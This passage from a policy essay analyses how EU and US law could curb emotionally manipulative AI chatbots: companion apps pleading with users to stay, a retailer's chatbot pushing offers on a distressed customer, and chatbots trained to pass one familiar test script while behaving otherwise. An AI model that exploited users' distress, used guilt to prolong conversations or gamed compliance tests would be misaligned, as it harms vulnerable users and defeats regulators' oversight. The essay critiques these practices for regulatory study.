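Article 17 is more relevant to companion apps than to shops. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the DFA and the proposed KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks that reward daily use, and certain AI interactions. A companion app that simulates a romantic relationship and sends messages pleading with the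 user to stay is an obvious candidate. Services would have to let adults turn such features off.

The proposal would also confirm in Article 3(3) that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that unfair-practices law protects. The manipulative goodbyes De Freitas and colleagues studied kept people talking but did not ask them to buy anything. Under this provision, the authorities could treat the extra minutes as the result of an unfair practice without tracing them to a purchase.

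Critics object mainly that the features would be on by default. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered requiring services to disable them by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. That figure excludes respondents who opposed EU action, so it is weak evidence of what consumers in general want.

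Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, defended the choice by saying that many adults like these features, such as streaks that encourage them to exercise or learn a language. She told journalists that the off switch would have to be "very visible". Stroebele Romero reports that Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the act for the Greens in the European Parliament, expects the switch to become another "stupid cookie banner".

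An off switch suits autoplay better than a companion app. Someone can turn off autoplay and still watch every video, but a companion's expressions of affection may be the reason its user pays for it. A lonely user is also unlikely to disable them when they influence her most. It would be more useful to let her keep the affection and turn off the pleas to stay. Domínguez de Olazábal adds that some addictive features may already be unlawful as manipulation, and she wants the text to make clear that offering a switch is no defence. With that wording, a company could not justify a manipulative goodbye by pointing to a setting the user left on.

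### Fines and the Commission's new powers

Switching from a directive to a regulation would replace 27 sets of national rules with one. It would also let the Commission enforce the rules itself, which it can do only if they apply directly. Under Article 35(6), the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In coordinated cases, the maximum fine available to national authorities would have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million where turnover figures are unavailable.

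The Commission could investigate only infringements that are widespread across the EU. Under the current rules on cooperation between consumer authorities, that means harm in at least two-thirds of member states, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the EU's population. A popular companion app might meet that test. A home-goods retailer operating in a few countries would not, so national authorities would still have to investigate its mattress offers with whatever staff and technical skill they have.

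### Reactions and the legislative process

Consumer groups and digital-rights groups both wanted action on unfair personalisation, but their reactions to the proposal differ in tone. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) supports the proposal and calls for "clear redlines" when websites exploit vulnerabilities. BEUC issued that statement the day before the Commission published the text, so it does not show that BEUC accepts the omission of the ban. In March, BEUC had complained about companies that profile consumers under labels such as "eating disorder" and "fragile senior" to target their weaknesses.

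In *Eine verpasste Chance*, a commentary for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Dachwitz (2026) calls the proposal a missed opportunity that leaves people exposed to online tracking and the trade in their data. If he is right, the act would restrict a few uses of people's data but not the collection that makes emotional profiles possible.

Three retail associations want legislators to focus on enforcement and real gaps in the law, without adding work for businesses that already comply, according to a statement published by EUbusiness (2026). The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time, according to Domínguez de Olazábal. That total covers everything from subscriptions to influencers, so it doesn't measure the value of a rule on emotional targeting alone.

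The DFA is still a proposal, and Parliament and the Council must agree on a text before it becomes law. Neither had taken a position when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reviewed it on 12 November. Parliament has passed resolutions calling for laws on addictive design and targeted advertising, and in February 2026 the Council recognised "the need to address existing regulatory gaps". Governments can agree that gaps exist without agreeing which ones, so the Council's statement is weaker support than it sounds.

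Some members of Parliament already want stronger protection for adults. Katarina Barley, a German Social Democrat, has called for services to switch off addictive features by default. In a committee debate two days before publication, the Danish Social Democrat Christel Schaldemose said that most people can be deceived online and that "we are all at risk". The liberal Jeannette Baljeu made a similar point. Members who hold that view could propose an amendment to restore the ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. They would have to decide whether the ban should apply only when a company knows a customer is vulnerable.

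As drafted, the act would apply 12 months after entering into force. According to the blog, that is short for a law that would require companies to redesign websites and apps across the EU. Until then, the 2005 directive continues to apply.

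## How a separate rule could be written

Members of the European Parliament who wanted to restore the ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities would have to decide what a seller may not do and how an authority could tell if a seller had done it. Campaigners, scholars and legislators have suggested five kinds of rule, which would require a company to tell customers that it infers their emotions, stop using those inferences to sell, stop adjusting its pitch to their reactions, act loyally towards them, or prove that its system treats them fairly. Several American states and the European Commission have already drafted such rules for chatbots, mostly to protect children or people seeking help with their mental health.

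### Telling the customer

Rosenberg wants companies to disclose whenever they monitor users' emotional or physiological reactions. The AI Act already requires this of systems that use biometric data, so a new law would mainly extend the duty to systems that analyze typed words. The home-goods retailer would have to put a notice above its chat window. The law would not make any useful service illegal, and an authority would have to prove only that the software estimated moods and that the notice was missing.

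The retailer could comply by putting the same notice on every chat, such as "this assistant may respond to how you feel". That notice would be true of almost any chatbot built on a language model, so customers would soon ignore it. Even a specific notice may have little effect. In the ebook experiment, a warning and a "Sponsored" label made no clear difference to how many people chose a sponsored book.

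Rosenberg also proposes that AI agents announce when they are promoting something and name the sponsor. An authority could check this from a transcript. The disclosure would help someone whose companion app recommends a mattress while she is talking about her break-up, but it would do less for the woman on the home-goods site, who already knows that the shop wants to sell her something.

### Banning the use of emotion to sell

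Rosenberg wants limits on how companies use emotional data, and Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat want to ban personalisation that exploits distress. A narrow version of such a ban might prohibit companies from using an estimate of a customer's emotional state to choose, time, price or word an offer, but allow them to use it for safety or customer service. The retailer could not use the woman's distress in its decision about the mattress, but its chatbot could still give her a helpline number or remind her that she can return what she buys.

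An authority would have to prove that the retailer had an estimate of the customer's emotional state and that the estimate affected the offer. The retailer could rename its distress score "purchase readiness", or switch to a substitute such as the hour of the night. It could also stretch the customer-service exception by describing a discount for an unhappy customer as a way to cheer her up. Customers would also lose some help, because a chatbot that detected that a buyer was anxious and suggested a cheaper, simpler product would break the rule. Legislators could avoid that by banning only uses that push a customer to spend more or decide faster.

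In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, Goutbeek (2026) proposes restricting advertising on any AI product that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. To carry advertisements, a provider would have to show that its chatbot doesn't respond to therapeutic concerns or simulate empathy. An authority could test this by posing as an unhappy user, without needing to know what the software infers. But a provider that wanted to keep its advertising might make its chatbot less helpful to people in distress.

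Such a restriction could also put chatbots out of reach of people who can't pay for them. Goutbeek replies that AI therapy that works belongs in the health system, and that people lose little if they can't get free therapy that doesn't work. This reply seems too hasty, since his own paper cites evidence that companion apps can reduce loneliness, and a lonely person isn't necessarily looking for therapy. As a fallback, he proposes banning paid influence inside a chatbot's answers. He points out that no major provider sells it yet, so few companies have revenue to defend. The ban wouldn't affect a shop whose chatbot recommends the shop's own mattress.

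### When there is no estimate to find

If an inspector asks the home-goods retailer for its emotion scores, the retailer may truthfully answer that it has none. A language model can process a message saying that the woman's partner has left and write an offer suited to her mood without producing a label or a number. To test whether the model had used her mood, an engineer could suppress any emotional signals inside it and see whether the offers changed. This test requires access to the model's internal workings, which a retailer renting the model from another company usually lacks.

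Utah's legislators avoided this problem by regulating what the user writes instead of what the software infers. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), in force since May 2025, covers chatbots that hold therapist-like conversations, if the company presents them as able to help with mental health or a reasonable person would think they can. The company may not use what a user types to decide whether to show her an advertisement, what to advertise or how to present it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $2,500, and a court can make the company give up what it earned. An authority has to show that the user's words affected the advertisement, but not that the software recognised an emotion.

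The Utah law has a large exception. A company may use what a user writes to decide when to advertise the chatbot itself, although it may not tailor the advertisement's wording to her. A mental-health app could therefore offer its paid version just after a user described a crisis. Advocacy groups have accused Replika of something similar. The law also covers only "content" that the user provides, which probably excludes when she logs in and how long she hesitates.

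Utah's rule, which bars mental-health chatbots from using people's words for advertising, would be too strict for a shop. People don't usually talk to a therapist to buy something, so the rule does little harm there. But a shopper tells a shop's chatbot what she wants to buy, and if the chatbot couldn't use her words, it couldn't recommend sheets that fit her bed.

One solution would be to divide the work between two systems. The first would read the conversation and pass on only product details, such as size, material and budget, and the second would choose offers from those details alone. An inspector could check a short record of what passed between them. Some product details would still reveal personal circumstances, since a request to replace double sheets with single ones hints at a break-up. The separation would also prevent some good recommendations, for instance to a widow who would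 prefer something that doesn't remind her of the old bedroom.

Alternatively, a law could forbid a difference in results, however the software produces it. It might say that a distressed customer must not receive more sales pressure than a calm customer with the same needs. An authority would test this with invented customers, but it would not be enough to compare two shoppers of whom only one mentions a break-up, because a break-up can also change what someone needs. A person who suddenly sleeps alone may need different bedding, and a person who can't sleep may need a mattress. The comparison therefore needs a calm customer with the same practical needs. The offer rates in this table are invented.

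| What the invented customer says | Share offered a mattress |
|---|---|
| She needs new sheets | 10% |
| Her partner has left for a job abroad, and a late coffee is keeping her awake | 15% |
| Her partner has moved out, and she is too upset to sleep | 20% |

Half of the apparent effect of the break-up comes from her practical situation and half from her distress. The authority would need more conversations to detect this smaller gap. With the same statistical standards as before, it would need about 900 in each group to distinguish 15% from 20%, compared with about 196 to distinguish 10% from 20%. It would also have to vary the wording, since a company could train its chatbot to behave well on one familiar script.

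Legislators would have to specify how large a difference is illegal, because with enough conversations even a trivial one becomes statistically significant. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for discrimination in hiring. If an employer selected people from one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, the agencies generally treated that as evidence of discrimination. In the table, the calm customer with the same needs gets offers at three-quarters of the distressed customer's rate, so the retailer would fail a comparable test. Any such threshold would permit some exploitation below it, but companies would know what to measure before releasing a chatbot. They could run the test without profiling real customers, which avoids the vulnerability paradox.

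### Banning the feedback loop

Rosenberg considers a ban on real-time feedback loops, in which an AI agent keeps adjusting its tactics to a person's reactions, the most direct remedy. The ban would apply even if the system never labelled the person's emotion, since a reaction could be a frown, a pause or the words "I'm not sure".

The rule would not cover the chatbot's first mattress offer to the woman at midnight, because she announced the break-up before it had tried to sell her anything and so was not reacting to a pitch. It would apply only if she hesitated and the chatbot then made a second, reworded offer. The rule would also not cover the scripted goodbyes in companion apps, because each is a single fixed reply.

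Read broadly, the ban would cover almost every sales conversation. If the woman says a mattress is too expensive and the chatbot shows her a cheaper one, it has detected a reaction and adjusted, and she would probably be glad. Legislators could limit the ban to involuntary reactions, such as changes in pulse or facial expression, but then it would miss typed messages. Rosenberg objects to agents that "optimize their persuasive impact", which suggests another limit. An authority could look for that aim in the chatbot's instructions and in what its developers rewarded during training.

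Companies could respond by training their chatbots between conversations instead of during them. A retailer might analyse thousands of past chats, work out which replies led to the most sales among people who mentioned a separation, and retrain its chatbot every week. The chatbot would not learn from any customer in real time, but earlier customers' reactions would still shape its replies. The retailer could also reward the chatbot for customer satisfaction instead of sales and get much the same behaviour if satisfied customers tend to buy more.

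### A duty of loyalty

Some American legal scholars would regulate the relationship between companies and their users instead of the technique. Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that online companies entrusted with personal data should owe their users duties like those doctors and lawyers owe their clients. In 2021 Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a duty of loyalty for privacy law, which would bar a company from using data or designing its products against the interests of people who trust it.

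If the home-goods retailer owed the woman such a duty, its chatbot could offer her a mattress only if that served her interests. An authority would need to show a conflict of interest and a choice that favoured the company, but nothing about emotion. It would be hard to decide what her interests are, since a better mattress may be good for her whatever the seller's motive. The duty would also change the nature of a shop, which customers expect to sell at a profit. A retailer could state in its terms that its chatbot is a salesperson, not an adviser.

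The duty suits a companion app or a general-purpose assistant better, because people confide in them and may take their recommendations as advice. Calo's estate agent, who acts for the buyer but earns more if the buyer pays more, is in a similar position. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company that depends on advertising can't easily be loyal to its users while its directors answer to shareholders. Courts might have to forbid some free services funded by advertising if they took the duty seriously; otherwise, companies could carry on as before while promoting themselves as loyal.

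Goutbeek's second proposal is a duty of care, which would require companies to take precautions against harm. It is less demanding than a duty of loyalty, which forbids a company to put its own interests first. The duty of care would apply to AI that people observably use in emotionally sensitive ways, however the company markets it. Providers would have to involve clinicians in design, monitor outcomes and refer people to professional help. They could not use guilt to keep someone in a conversation, and they would need plans for users whose AI companion shuts down. A provider that didn't want these obligations would have to discourage health-related use.

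### What legislators have written for companion chatbots

Legislators have mostly preferred specific duties and bans to a general duty of loyalty. California enacted SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025). Washington followed with *ESHB 2225* (Washington State Legislature), and New York with *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate). The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act in September 2026. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) examines the proposal's Article 14, which covers AI companions and general chatbots.

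| Law | Who is protected | Main rule on emotional influence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | All users, with extra rules for minors | Crisis protocol, but no limit on advertising | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Mainly minors | Measures against manipulative ways of prolonging an emotional relationship | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| New York, S9051B | Minors, and users whose age the company hasn't checked | No emotional appeals or unprompted questions about feelings; limited memory | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
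| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Minors | No simulated relationships likely to create emotional dependency; limited memory | Proposed |

SB 243 doesn't apply to a chatbot used only for customer service, so it probably exempts the home-goods retailer. But it requires operators of companion chatbots to recognise some emotions, so a flat ban on inferring emotion would conflict with it. An operator may not run a companion chatbot without a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 it must report how often it referred people to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, without waiting for an authority to act.

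Washington's law comes closest to a rule on emotional selling. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the manipulative techniques the law restricts include asking minors for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". A judge could recognise such a request in a transcript without knowing what the software inferred. A similar rule for adults would apply to a chatbot that told the woman she deserved a new bed after what her partner had done, but not to one that politely offered the same mattress without mentioning him.

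New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bans twelve categories of features. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a blog post based on the bill's text, lists among them flattery, emotional appeals, and the use of personal information the chatbot learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

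This law could affect shops as well as companion apps. According to Bot Mutiny, it exempts a customer-service chatbot only if the chatbot can't discuss anything else. A shopping assistant that consoles a customer about her break-up might fail that condition. The retailer would then have to check its customers' ages or remove the banned features for everyone, so even the woman at midnight might get some protection from a law written for minors. The Business Council, a business group, opposed an earlier version in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, objecting that it would also cover educational and general-purpose tools. According to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*, it is also hard to separate companions from customer-service bots under the Washington and Oregon laws. That is partly because the same language model can be either, depending on what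 the customer says to it.

In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their existing consumer-protection laws, without waiting for the new laws to take effect. They allege that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Associated Press).

### Dependency and memory

Article 14 of the KIDS Act would ban companies from simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, so an authority would have to judge a pattern that builds over weeks. It would also have to decide when attachment becomes dependency, and that point may differ between a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old. Roeingh adds that Article 14 doesn't expressly address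 training, although training can make a model agreeable and warm without anyone designing a "relationship" feature.

The limit on memory is easier to test. By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, or any analysis derived from it, unless safety requires doing so. Like Utah's law, this rule doesn't depend on finding an emotion label, because it covers the conversation itself as well as any distress score.

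But a chatbot may need its memory to notice that a child is in danger. Suppose a 15-year-old mentions suicide on Monday evening and writes on Tuesday that he has given away his guitar. The second message is alarming only to someone who remembers the first. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a survey finding that 14% of French 11- and 12-year-olds who use generative AI confide in it, so such conversations may not be rare.

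Article 14's safety exception allows the chatbot to use Monday's message, but the company can't know on Monday which conversations will matter later, so it would have to keep them all, or at least warnings drawn from them. It could let a separate safety system read old conversations and alert the chatbot only when there is a risk, while keeping the records out of the chatbot's ordinary replies and away from anyone selling anything. An authority would then have to check that the company really kept the records separate. Bot Mutiny's list of New York's banned features mentions no safety exception to the twelve-hour limit. If there is none, the conflict would be sharper there.

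A memory limit could also give a company a reason to exploit information quickly, before losing it. If New York's rule covered the woman at midnight, its twelve-hour limit would stop the retailer from using her news for an offer the next afternoon, but not that night. A required delay before selling to distressed people would probably protect them better than a memory limit.

Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) welcomed the proposal's inclusion of general chatbots and asked for clearer definitions and independent verification. Even with those changes, Article 14 would not cover adults.

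### Making the company prove it

Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat would shift the burden of proof to companies. A company would have to assess how its design affects behaviour, log its design decisions and document its experiments. Authorities would get access to its A/B tests and its systems' goals. In claims for compensation, courts would presume that an unfair practice had caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise.

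If the test with matched groups showed that upset customers got more mattress offers, the retailer would have to justify the difference or change its chatbot. The retailer might show that the extra offers went to people who had asked about beds, or that returns did not rise in its own experiment.

However, the burden of proof can't replace a rule about what is forbidden. A company told to prove that its chatbot is "fair" could produce a long report without making clear what it had proved. A limit on how differently the chatbot may treat distressed customers would give the company something definite to measure. Without one, companies could choose easy tests, hire friendly auditors or give inspectors more logs than they could review.

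Under Utah's mental-health chatbot law, paperwork can take the place of results. According to the National Law Review, a company accused of breaking the law has a defence if, among other conditions, it has created, maintained and implemented a policy that meets the law's requirements and has filed it with the state. A policy may improve behaviour, but it is little evidence of what the chatbot does with a particular user. California's legislators asked for more in September 2026, when they required chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit, as Levy reports.

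Goutbeek would add public ratings of AI companions, modelled on Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars since 1997. Euro NCAP can't ban a car, but after the Rover 100 got one star, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making it. Later, five-star cars had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than two-star cars, though some of that difference may come from careful drivers choosing safer cars.

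A chatbot is harder to rate than a car because its maker can change it the day after the test, and because some harmful behaviour appears only after months of conversation. Testers would have to rate chatbots often, using accounts that the company couldn't recognise. Tests and audits wouldn't forbid any useful service, but they would cost money, and a small retailer might give up its chatbot or buy one from a large company that had already paid for the checks. The KIDS Act eases that burden by exempting micro and small enterprises from monitoring their chatbots after release. If a law on emotional selling did the same, a small home-goods shop could keep using a chatbot that had learned, after its first test, to pressure unhappy customers.
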